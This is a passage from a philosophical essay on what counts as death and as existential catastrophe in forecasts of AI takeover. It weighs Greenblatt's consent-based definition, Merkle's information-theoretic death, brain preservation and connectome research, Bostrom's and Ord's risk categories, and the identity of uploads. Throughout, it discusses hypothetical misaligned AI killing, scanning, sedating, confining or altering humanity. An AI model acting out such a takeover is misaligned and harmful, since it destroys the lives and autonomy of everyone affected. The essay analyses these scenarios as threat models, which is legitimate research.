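Another commenter under the Redwood Research notes suspected that a significant part of the population would find these alternatives more frightening than death. Many religious people, for instance, might rather die and hope that their souls continue than end up as uploads in an alien zoo.

Suppose an AI uploads all eight billion people without asking, and 60% of them wouldn't accept this on reflection. Under Greenblatt's definition, 4.8 billion people have died, even though all eight billion emulations are awake. Extinction requires every human to be dead, so a single person who accepted being uploaded would be enough to prevent it, even if the other 7,999,999,999 counted as dead.

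These results are reasonable if "death" measures how much people have lost, since the same event can be very bad for one person and very good for another. They are much stranger if "death" means that someone no longer exists. If two neighbours go through the same scanner and wake up in the same simulation, then normally either both have survived or both have died, whatever they thought of the procedure.

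Greenblatt's definition is least convincing when it counts someone as dead because she hates her life after uploading. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of digitised people ruled by permanent dictators, the dictators are presumably fine with being uploaded, so they count as alive. Their victims count as dead, even though they are awake and suffering. If the AI had put people with biological bodies under the same dictators, the victims would have counted as alive, because nobody had uploaded or modified them. It is also odd that whether uploading killed someone can depend on what happens much later. If the dictators fell after a century and their victims ended up glad to have been uploaded, the definition would imply that uploading had never killed them.

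It would be clearer to count the victims as living people whose fate is as bad as death. Greenblatt already recognises that category in a separate footnote, and his 2024 estimate included such people in the same total as the dead. Classifying the victims this way wouldn't make a takeover any less terrible, and it would make clear that there was still someone to rescue. But forecasters would then have to decide whether uploaded people survive, a question Greenblatt's definition avoided by relying on what each of them would accept.

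## The view that a preserved person is not yet dead

The third view holds that a person is not yet dead if enough of their brain's structure still exists for someone to rebuild their mind. Under Greenblatt's definition, by contrast, whether a woman survives a brain scan can depend on how she feels about it. The best-known version of the third view comes from Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who supports cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

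In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle counts a person as dead if the structures that encode her memory and personality are so damaged that they can't be recovered, even in principle. She isn't dead by this criterion if someone could still infer what those structures were like. Merkle first published the criterion in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), which describes cryonics as a way to transport terminally ill patients to the medical facilities of the late 21st or 22nd century.

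He compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but its data survive on the disk, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine without losing any of them. Nobody could do that after burning the disk and stirring the ashes, which is roughly what cremation does to a brain.

### Why tie death to information?

Merkle thinks that doctors' criteria for death are lists of conditions that current treatment can't reverse. In a 1994 article in the magazine *Cryonics*, he points out that these criteria changed greatly over the previous century, and he expects them to change as much over the next.

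Suppose two men's hearts stop in the same way, one in 1900 and the other today. Doctors declare the first man dead and revive the second. The first man died soon afterwards, but it would be odd to say that he was already dead when his heart stopped and that the second man, in the same physical condition, was not. Merkle wants a definition of death that doesn't depend on the equipment available, so he concludes that only a loss that no technology could ever reverse should count as death.

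Merkle also collects old reports of premature burial, including a claim that nearly 2% of the people exhumed from one American cemetery had been buried alive. Even if this is true, it doesn't help his argument much, because those people were alive by anyone's definition and were buried by mistake. His argument needs cases in which doctors correctly judged that they could do nothing, but later doctors could have done something, and resuscitation provides many of these.

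Merkle uses "in principle" to refer to the limits of what any technology could do. He can't mean whatever the conservation of information would allow, since cremation is his standard example of death. Physicists generally think that the fundamental laws conserve information, so a perfect record of the smoke, heat and ash from a cremation might in theory reveal what the brain was like. Merkle accepts that his judgements would have to change if our understanding of technology's limits did, and he notes that some kinds of time travel would make even cremation reversible.

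The criterion is also vague about partial losses. If a stroke destroys a tenth of a woman's memories and preservation damages another tenth, she presumably isn't dead. But Merkle doesn't say how much she would have to lose to count as dead.

### How supporters of brain preservation use the criterion

Merkle's main example of good preservation is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy tested on rabbit and pig brains. They pumped a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to hold the brain's structure in place. They gradually added antifreeze over several hours, then cooled the brain to −135 °C, where it turned glassy without forming ice. Merkle says a person preserved this way would indisputably be legally and clinically dead, but probably not dead in his sense.

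She couldn't simply be thawed, though, and in that respect she is more like a file on a disk than a sleeping person. The fixative stops all the brain's normal chemistry, so reviving her would take either molecular repair or a scan and an emulation.

The speed of preservation also matters. Merkle argues that synapses (the connections between brain cells) remain identifiable for at least several hours after the blood stops flowing. But acting quickly is not always enough. In one study he cites in *Cryonics*, researchers tried to preserve the brains of five patients within half an hour of clinical death. Two brains kept excellent structure. In another two, pressure inside the brain kept the fixative out, and in the fifth patient, disease had already replaced about four-fifths of the brain tissue with fluid. Billions of people would face the same problem in the ending of *AI 2027* in which robots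 scan the brains of the dead, and on Merkle's criterion, whether a particular victim was dead could depend on how soon a robot reached her.

In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle claims that there is no evidence that current cryonics procedures cause information-theoretic death. Some evidence supports him, including a demonstration that memory in simple organisms survives cooling to a glassy state. But nobody has read a memory out of a preserved human brain, so the lack of evidence against preservation is partly due to the lack of a direct test.

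More recent advocates include the neuroscientists Kenneth Hayworth and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston. Their case depends heavily on the claim that long-term memories are part of the brain's physical structure and don't need constant activity to survive. Some heart and artery operations offer good evidence for this. Surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?* that patients still have their long-term memories afterwards. Supporters of preservation can reasonably ask why a person must be dead after a century without electrical brain activity if patients survive an hour without it.

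Some people also see brain preservation as a way to reduce the risk from AI. More than 60 million people die each year, and anyone who expects a safe superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to want it soon. In 2026, Nick Bostrom worked through a simple version of the choice between rushing and not building it. Suppose a woman can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one. Rushing then raises her life expectancy unless the chance that the AI kills everyone is above about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

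Preservation would give her a better reason to wait. If she had, say, a one in four chance of being revived into the same long life, and the later AI were safe, then

value of waiting = 40 + (0.25 × 1,400) = 390 years

Rushing would now be better for her only if the risk were below about 72%. That is a large change, but 72% is still an alarming risk to accept, so preservation would weaken the temptation to rush without removing it.

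This argument works only if a person in storage still has something to gain. Someone who accepts it could not easily say that an AI kills people merely by turning them into complete, well-kept records. A cryonics organisation intends to revive the people it stores and the AI might never intend to, but Merkle's criterion does not depend on intentions.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024 on whether a brain's structure would be enough. They contacted people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. Of those reached, 33 people in the first group (12%) and 279 in the second (7%) responded. About three-quarters of the 312 respondents finished the survey.

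| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in theory read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a well-preserved brain retains enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
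| How likely is it that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a preserved brain? | Median 40% |
| The same, but with recordings of that brain's activity from before preservation? | Median 62% |

The 41% is a poor guide to what a typical neuroscientist thinks, because estimates of the chance that the memories would be there clustered near 10% and 75%. The memory specialists were less optimistic than the conference group, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the sample was so small that the gap could be due to chance.

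The survey also asked respondents to imagine that a laboratory animal had been preserved perfectly, so the results don't show how likely it is that any actual person in storage could be revived. The questions were about memory, which is only part of what makes someone who she is. Response rates were low, and the authors' affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation ("biostasis" is another word for this kind of preservation). However, the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for preservation were especially keen to reply.

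The results still matter for Merkle's criterion. Even if all experts adopted it, they would disagree about whether a perfectly preserved person was dead, because they disagree about what her brain still contains.

### How far brain mapping has got

The most advanced work on whole brains involves very small animals. To make a connectome (a map of the connections between brain cells), researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use AI to trace each cell through the stack. People then correct the AI's mistakes.

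In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's central nervous system (*Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, Scientific Frontline, 2026). In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues, including Hayworth, published the male equivalent in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Januszewski and Jain, in *A connectomics milestone* (2026), describe the male diagram as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many, and they say modelling it "remains out of reach".

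Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mapping costs have fallen to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

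A map also isn't an emulation, a word Zanichelli and colleagues reserve for a model that behaves like the original brain because it has the same internal causes. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate her style very well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An AI that kept only people's emails and videos would have much the same problem, and on Merkle's criterion those people would be dead.

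In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model has more than 125,000 neurons but comes largely from work that another team published in 2024. Eon added the connection to a simulated body but hadn't released that part. It aims to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

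Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how much the modellers had to add. The 2024 model takes only the layout and the number of contacts from the map. A separate machine-learning system predicts whether each connection excites or inhibits, and every neuron gets the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell. The model did predict which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and experiments on living flies confirmed some of its predictions but not others. These results are impressive for a model with so many guesses, but reaching for sugar is an instinct that flies share, so they are little evidence of whether a map could recover what one particular fly had learned.

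Respondents to the 2024 survey gave median dates of 2045 for a 50% chance of emulating a roundworm with 302 neurons, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. A superintelligent AI, which would control the people in these takeover scenarios, might succeed much sooner, so these dates are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of when an AI could solve it.

### What might a scan leave out?

Critics of the third view can accept Merkle's definition and still argue that a scan would miss something essential. A wiring map doesn't show how strong the signal is at each connection or how that connection changes with learning. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopes capture very little about the molecules that set these properties. Asked what else might be necessary to read a memory, 46.5% of survey respondents chose recordings of changing brain activity.

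Neuroscientists haven't settled where the brain stores memories, either. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, say that most research supports a role for synapses but conclusive evidence is still missing. Smythies (2015), in *Off the beaten track*, discusses three more speculative ideas, in which events inside or between molecules help store memories.

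Supporters can reply that researchers expect the fixative to keep proteins, fats and genetic material roughly where they were, even though today's microscopes record little of this. The brain's electrical activity stops, but it also stops in the surgical patients, and their memories survive.

This is a better defence of preserved brains than of stored scans, which hold only what the scanner measured. When mature cells from the hippocampus (a region important for memory) get cold, many of the tiny spines that carry their connections disappear. The spines grow back in the same places when the cells warm up, so something in the tissue must store their locations. A scan that recorded only the visible spines would miss it.

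An AI would also have to choose how much to store. Merkle's *Cryonics* article quotes a rough estimate that the cerebral cortex holds about 1.25 terabytes of learned information. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain, at the resolution needed for mapping, would need at least 2 billion terabytes. If an AI compressed everyone's scans by discarding detail it wrongly thought unimportant, it could destroy eight billion people in Merkle's sense.

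An AI could avoid some of these problems by recording people's brain activity while they were still alive. The survey's respondents thought a faithful emulation was considerably more likely with such recordings, so an AI that planned to scan people from the start might save much more of each person than one that collected their bodies after a war.

Some critics complain that nobody can ever prove preserved people irrecoverable, because a supporter can always appeal to better technology. *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics* (2010) answers that discoveries about memory could refute cryonics. If researchers learned how the brain stores memories and showed that freezing always destroys that mechanism, better technology wouldn't help. That seems right, although such a discovery would refute only the preservation methods that cause the damage, and supporters could switch to a different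 method.

### People whom nobody will ever recover

A woman's brain could remain recoverable for a million years while everyone who could have recovered her is dead or uninterested. It may seem perverse to say she isn't dead, since she will never think or feel anything again and her prospects are no better than those of someone whose body burned.

Supporters can point out that we don't normally define death by what other people are going to do. If a ship's crew abandons a sailor on an island with no food, he is doomed but still alive until he starves. If paramedics decide not to treat an unconscious patient who could be saved, their decision leads to her death, and they may be to blame for it, but she isn't dead as soon as they make it.

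The comparison is limited because the sailor is still breathing and thinking. The unconscious patient is also physically active in ways that a preserved brain is not, and a file on a drive is not active at all. These examples show that a person with a poor prognosis can still be alive, but not that a completely inactive record is alive. Merkle's criterion mostly assumes an answer to the separate question of whether a mind that never runs still exists.

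Merkle gives a practical reason not to call such people dead. He observes that our obligation to look after someone ends when she dies, and she becomes remains to be disposed of. Someone who calls the woman in storage dead is therefore likely to stop maintaining the freezer, which makes her irrecoverable. If we call her a patient, we are still obliged to look after her, even if nobody yet knows how to help her.

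That reason is strongest when somebody is willing to help. If the AI controls everything and will never run the scans, no human is left to look after the archive, and the AI is unlikely to care which word we used. In a forecast written today, "dead" also serves mainly to tell people what to expect. A reader who was told she would not be dead would have good reason to feel misled if this meant that an AI would store her on a drive nobody would ever open.

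### Legal and medical death

Doctors and courts already treat people in cryonic storage as dead. Merkle accepts this, but he thinks legal, clinical and information-theoretic death are different. A court may declare a sailor dead while he is alive on an island. If a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, a hospital may declare her dead when her heart stops, even though doctors could have revived her.

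Courts have practical reasons to declare a person dead. A widower may want to remarry, and heirs need to know who owns the house. If every preserved person counted as legally alive, their families might wait centuries to settle these matters. A court can declare a preserved person dead without claiming to know what future technology could recover, much as it does with the missing sailor. So legal practice isn't strong evidence against Merkle, and it would matter even less after a takeover that left no courts or heirs.

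Ordinary usage is harder for Merkle to dismiss. Most people would say a man was dead if doctors had filled his body with fixative and frozen it, and they would mean more than that he was legally dead. Merkle expects people to change their minds as medicine advances, and they might if someone were revived. Until then, he is proposing a new use of the word "dead", and anyone who adopts it in a forecast should say so.

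### What the criterion implies for a stored scan

Merkle wrote mainly about preserved brains, but his reasoning also applies to brain scans stored as files. He argues that a brain is a physical object and that enough data can describe any physical object of limited size. He concludes that a digital description could capture a mind completely, much as an MP3 captures a song. If the scan is complete, and running it would bring back the same person rather than a copy, the woman whose body died in the scanner is not dead while the record lasts.

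If the AI held three identical copies of her scan, deleting two would then not harm her, but deleting the last would kill her. Merkle's criterion also reverses Soares's verdict on the sympathetic person who wipes the drive before a cruel buyer can collect it. Wiping the drive would kill everyone whose only record was on it, and the best defence would be that it was a mercy killing.

People stored as data could also die without the AI deleting anything. Storage devices fail, and an AI that lost interest in the archive might stop replacing them. An essay on the cryonics site Biostasis discusses whether people in low-temperature storage are safer from information-theoretic death than people alive today, and suggests that some might prefer to stay in storage until revival is the safer choice. For people on an AI's drive, the danger would depend on how many copies there were and how well the AI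 maintained them. They could all die thousands of years after the takeover, when the last readable copy failed.

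## The view that lost potential matters more than who is alive

People who hold the fourth view judge a takeover by how much of humanity's potential it puts out of reach, so they don't need to decide whether a woman stored on an AI's drive is dead. If the AI had instead left her and everyone else healthy and fairly happy on an Earth they could never leave or govern, nobody would have died, but people who hold this view would still say that humanity had lost nearly everything.

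In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and defined existential risks as those that are terminal for all of humankind. Terminal risks, the most severe kind, either destroy their victims or cripple them so badly that they can no longer live the kind of life they want. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence.

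Those three examples resemble killing, sedating and confining a population. Bostrom claimed only that nobody recovers from them, not that they are equally bad. But a life sentence is terminal because it stops the prisoner from living as he wants to, and many people want little more than a home, a family and some interesting work. If an AI let them have these things, humanity as a whole could suffer a terminal loss while most individuals did not.

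Bostrom revised the definition in a 2013 paper. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the revised version covers threats of premature extinction and threats to humanity's "potential for desirable future development". He needed the word "premature" because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down. The word "desirable" matters for AI because a machine civilisation could spread across galaxies and contain nothing of value.

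The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes. The classes depend on the idea of technological maturity, which roughly means having nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible.

- Extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismal and impossible to put right.
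- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later loses them for good.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He classifies catastrophes by the kind of future they lock humanity into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but in "a terrible form, with little or no value".

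### Classifying the five outcomes

Neither Bostrom nor Ord classified the five outcomes in this dispute, but their definitions give fairly clear answers if the AI doesn't count as part of humanity.

| Outcome | Bostrom's class | Ord's class |
|---|---|---|
| No trace left | Extinction | Extinction |
| Stored scans never run | Extinction, or permanent stagnation if the scans count as people | Extinction, or unrecoverable collapse if the scans count as people |
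| Sedated population | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Altered population | Flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if they never reach maturity | Unrecoverable dystopia, if their new lives have little value |
| Confined population | Permanent stagnation | Closest to unrecoverable dystopia |

If a takeover happened long after humanity had reached technological maturity with good prospects, any of these outcomes would be subsequent ruination for Bostrom.

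All five can therefore be existential catastrophes, including confinement in which nobody dies. *Existential catastrophe*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that humanity can fail to fulfil its potential even if the species survives indefinitely. In 2002, Bostrom's examples of permanent stagnation, which he then called a "crunch", already included Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are drugged and mostly content. Confinement fits Ord's definition better than it fits his categories, because a pleasant life under AI supervision is hardly "terrible".

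Read literally, "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes an AI built on Earth. If that AI killed everyone and then colonised the galaxy, intelligent life from Earth would have survived and reached technological maturity, so the outcome would be a flawed realisation rather than extinction. In 2002, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence under both headings. In his example of extinction, an AI asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

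In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) avoids part of this problem by adding sentience. Her best definition of an extinction catastrophe is the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Under this definition, an AI that felt nothing would cause extinction if it killed everyone, even if it later spread across many galaxies.

The altered population is the least certain case of the five. Ord wouldn't object to change as such, though some writers treat the loss of distinctively human attributes as a kind of extinction. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. If an AI rewired people to want something worthwhile and then gave them the resources to pursue it, they might fulfil a good deal of humanity's potential, though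 it would still be an appalling thing to do to them.

These classifications also assume that the situation is permanent, which nobody living through it could know. Greaves considers a totalitarian takeover that looks permanent but has a small chance of collapsing. If a catastrophe means an actual loss of most of the future's value, people can't be sure one has happened until much later. If it means a loss of *expected* value, they can call the takeover a catastrophe immediately, and it still counts as one if their descendants escape after 10,000 years.

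### How much the outcomes differ in value

Existential catastrophes can differ greatly in value. Nate Soares, working with Rob Bensinger, has used a seven-grade scale for futures: strong utopia, weak utopia, "pretty good", conscious meh, unconscious meh, weak dystopia and strong dystopia. A strong utopia realises nearly all of the value the future could hold. The two "meh" grades are for futures that fall short of pretty good but are no worse than an empty universe, and they differ in whether there is much conscious experience. A weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe. A strong dystopia is roughly what would happen if something deliberately minimised everything humans value. Soares gives it less than a 0.5% chance whether humans, aliens or AI end up in control.

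A future can be an existential catastrophe and still rank well above the worst outcomes on this scale. Soares thinks permanently giving up on superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could have been, which sounds like permanent stagnation. But he also thinks people left alone might eventually settle many of the stars and live happily there. It would be odd to use the same term for that future and for a universe full of torture without saying which you meant.

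The scale is less useful for comparing the five outcomes with each other, because it covers everything within humanity's reach, and after a takeover almost all of that belongs to the AI. Soares expects misaligned AI to leave a "valueless wasteland" by default. If he is right, killing, storing or sedating everyone leads to an unconscious meh future. Confining everyone in comfort leads to much the same future, but with one pleasant solar system in it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly groups extinction with misaligned AI takeover as futures of roughly zero value, although he stresses that humanity could also survive and still achieve far less than it might have.

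If the AI tortured the people in that one solar system and left nothing of value elsewhere, the future would be worse than an empty universe and would count as a weak dystopia. How the AI treats a single planet could therefore determine whether the future's value is positive or negative, while changing it only slightly relative to the whole scale.

### Keeping one part in 10²³

The argument for ignoring that planet came up in the thread about MIRI's strategy, when one participant said that humans keeping only a solar system or two would be an "utter loss scenario". Habryka was less sure, because he felt very differently about all the stars exploding and about the Earth exploding, and he didn't think he was good enough at morality to confidently dismiss the difference. The reply was that there is some difference, but that losing all but about one part in 10²³ of the resources for "life and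 fun and goodness" is extremely close to losing everything.

The number is in the range of common estimates for how many stars the observable universe contains, so one part in 10²³ is about one solar system. The argument then needs a further assumption, that value rises in proportion to resources:

value kept ÷ value possible ≈ 1 ÷ 10²³

This view is correct if twice as many stars can support twice as many good lives, and twice as many good lives are twice as valuable. On those assumptions, the value of the confined population's lives is negligible compared with the lost potential under any plausible estimate of the number of stars.

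But even a tiny share of the reachable universe's potential could be large. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital lives. One part in 10²³ of that is 10³⁵, whereas only about 10¹¹ people have ever been born. A confined population that could use its whole solar system to run emulations might therefore outnumber everyone in history by a factor of about 10²⁴. However, the AI might forbid this, and the people might not want it.

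Even a slight concern for humans could make the share much larger. If an AI gave people a billionth of 10²³ stars to use as they liked, they would have 10¹⁴ stars, as many as in hundreds of galaxies like ours. Under the proportional assumption, they would still have lost 99.9999999% of what was possible. Similarly, a billionaire who loses 99.9% of his money has lost nearly everything but still has a million dollars.

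Someone could reject the proportional assumption. Perhaps a civilisation of ten billion people with good lives, great art and a deep understanding of physics already achieves half of what would make a future worth having, and another galaxy of similar people adds less than the first planet did. Confinement might then preserve much of the value, if the AI left people free enough to achieve these things. Habryka's reaction to the two explosions fits this kind of view, though he offered it as a doubt and didn't argue for a theory.

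### What happens to people now alive

Another reply is that we should count effects on people rather than resources. On a person-affecting approach to ethics, roughly, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Nobody is worse off because a distant galaxy lacks inhabitants who would otherwise have existed. Greaves says it is unclear what this approach implies about how bad extinction is. The approach implies much more clearly that killing eight billion people tomorrow would be worse than letting them live out their lives in comfortable confinement.

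The two approaches could lead people to spend money very differently. Imagine that the chance of a takeover is 20%, and that someone can fund only one of two projects. The first would guarantee that an AI spared everyone and left them one pleasant solar system. The second would reduce the chance of takeover from 20% to 19.99%. On Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive,

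lives saved by sparing everyone = 20% × 50% × 8 billion = 800 million

lives saved by reducing the risk = 0.01% × 50% × 8 billion = 400,000

The guarantee saves 2,000 times as many people as the tiny reduction in risk. But if value is proportional to resources, and humanity would otherwise use them well, the guarantee preserves only about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ of the possible value, while the reduction in risk preserves 10⁻⁴. On those assumptions, the reduction in risk is about 50 billion billion times better. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to give some independent weight to people now alive, even if they also care a great deal about humanity's potential in space.

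Caring about people now alive doesn't always make confinement look mild. The woman in Bostrom's 2026 model could expect 1,400 more years with a safe superintelligence but only 40 without one. If the AI confined her and let her age normally, she would lose 1,360 years, or 97% of her life expectancy in the safe future, compared with all 1,400 if it killed her immediately.

Most people would say that a woman who dies at 80 in her own bed has suffered a very different fate from one whom an AI kills at 40, even if a better world would have kept both alive for centuries. Still, the calculation is a problem for anyone who thinks that lost potential is only about strangers in the far future. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, when he wrote that if a desirable future includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to it 80 years from now would be an existential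 disaster, because almost everyone would have died first. He made an exception for people whom cryonics had successfully preserved, and left open whether to define "desirable" this way.

Critics who aren't mainly concerned with population ethics have also objected to Bostrom's high threshold. Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which fits Bostrom's own description of curtailed potential. Bostrom did classify genocide as a terminal risk, but only at a local scale.

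The objection has some force in a takeover. An AI that kept only 10,000 people, all from one culture, as specimens and let their descendants repopulate the Earth would have permanently destroyed thousands of languages and traditions. If the AI later broke down and the survivors' descendants settled the stars, this might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

### Three positions on an archive that nobody opens

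The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, and uses this distinction to divide views about human extinction into three positions. Nearly everyone agrees that dying out would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them against their will before their time. The positions differ in what else they claim about extinction.

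On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that people suffer or die early in the process, so if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a version of this view and argues that a violent extinction would be so terrible that we have strong reasons to prevent it.

An equivalence theorist judges an archive of unrun scans by how the AI filled it. It would be terrible if the AI tore people from their homes and scanned them while they were terrified. If it scanned everyone painlessly in their sleep, the verdict depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicureans think it doesn't, because nobody is left to be harmed, so they would presumably find nothing bad in a scan that nobody noticed. Most other people would say that the AI had taken decades of life from each person on the drive. They could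 say this even if they accepted Merkle's criterion and denied that those people were dead, because each person would still have lost those decades.

The archive could also affect how people feel as the end approaches. Torres argues that extinction may cause a special kind of despair, because people can no longer comfort themselves with the thought that the world will go on. People who believed that the AI would one day run the scans might feel less of this despair, though those who had read about cruel buyers might feel worse.

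On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad as well, because of everything that will never happen. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing 100% is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Further-loss theorists disagree about what is lost, and therefore about what an archive might save.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would see no value in scans that nobody runs. Even a revival would be worth little to her if the AI had already taken the stars. Someone who mainly mourned lost human knowledge and memory might value the archive more, because it would still contain every song anyone had learned by heart. Günther Anders, an early philosopher of extinction, feared that the dead would die a second time when nobody was left to remember them. The scanned people would still hold those memories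 but never recall them. Samuel Scheffler lists singing, dancing, friendship and jokes among the things we would lose, and all of these need people who are awake.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing, often because human life involves so much suffering. Most of them still oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about. David Benatar, for instance, would accept it only if it came about through people choosing not to have children. He would therefore condemn the takeover. But on his view, it would be good that the silent archive left afterwards contained no suffering, and its lack of pleasure wouldn't be bad if nobody existed to miss it.

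An archive is still worse than an empty drive for a pro-extinctionist, because someone might run it and start the suffering again. Wiping it would remove that risk, but if the people on the drive aren't dead, it would also kill billions of them without their consent, which most pro-extinctionists reject. Those who also accepted Merkle's criterion would have to leave the drive alone and accept the risk that someone would find it and run it.

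### Existential catastrophe without death, and death without existential catastrophe

A happy confined population shows that an existential catastrophe need not be as bad as death for anyone in it. A worldwide agreement never to build superintelligence might be an even clearer case. If Soares is right about how much humanity would lose, such an agreement would be an existential catastrophe, yet people could vote for it, celebrate it and go on with their ordinary lives.

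About 60 million people die each year without an existential catastrophe, because their deaths don't destroy humanity's potential. Even the deaths of nearly everyone might not destroy it. If an AI killed seven billion people and then failed, and the survivors rebuilt civilisation over the next thousand years, most of the long-term future would still be open.

More controversially, it could happen to everyone. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that a superintelligent AI might *be* humanity, or at least have much of what is worth preserving in humanity, so we could regard it as our "worthy descendants". Greaves says that replacing *Homo sapiens* needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the replacements are intelligent and sentient. She adds that even replacement by an AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other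 beings with good lives.

Soares also believes that machines can be people, but he doesn't expect the AIs we are likely to build to leave a future like that. Even if they did, that would not undo what they had done to us. Suppose a worthy successor scanned eight billion people without asking, destroyed their bodies, left the scans unused on a drive, and filled the galaxy with joyful beings. Humanity's potential, broadly understood, might be fulfilled. But whether the AI had killed the people it scanned would still depend on whether a mind can exist when nothing is running it.

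## Whether a mind that is never run still exists

Whether a woman still exists while her scan sits in storage depends partly on whether running the scan would bring her back or only create someone new with her memories. *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024) similarly says that Merkle's criterion for death raises new problems about how survival relates to personal identity.

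### Would the emulation be the same person?

A person deciding whether to upload herself would want to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) treats these as separate questions and is much more confident about consciousness.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines tiny devices that replace a man's neurons one at a time, each responding to signals exactly as the old neuron did. The man behaves as before and notices nothing odd. If a wholly artificial brain couldn't be conscious, then either his consciousness vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, or it fades while he sincerely insists that everything looks normal. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. He concludes that the man probably stays fully conscious throughout, and that a good enough emulation of his brain would be conscious too.

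This argument covers only emulations that keep the brain's internal organisation. A commenter under Bensinger's post *When is a mind me?* worries about software that speeds up an emulation by replacing parts with simpler ones that give the same outputs. Enough of these replacements might leave something like a chatbot, which would claim to be conscious even if it were not. An AI that cared about humans only slightly, and wanted to use as few resources on them as possible, would have an obvious reason to make these replacements.

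Even a perfect conscious duplicate might be a different person. If a man has a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, and someone kills the man, he is dead even though the twin is fine. Something has to connect the person before the scan with the person after it, and philosophers disagree about what:

- On biological accounts, the same brain or organism has to survive. An emulation fails this test.
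- Psychological accounts require memories and other mental states that follow from the earlier ones in the right way. An emulation can pass.
- An account based on continuity of consciousness looks for an unbroken stream of experience. Chalmers thinks such a stream is very strong evidence that a person has continued. If it were also necessary, nobody could survive as a stored scan, but nobody could survive a deep anaesthetic either.

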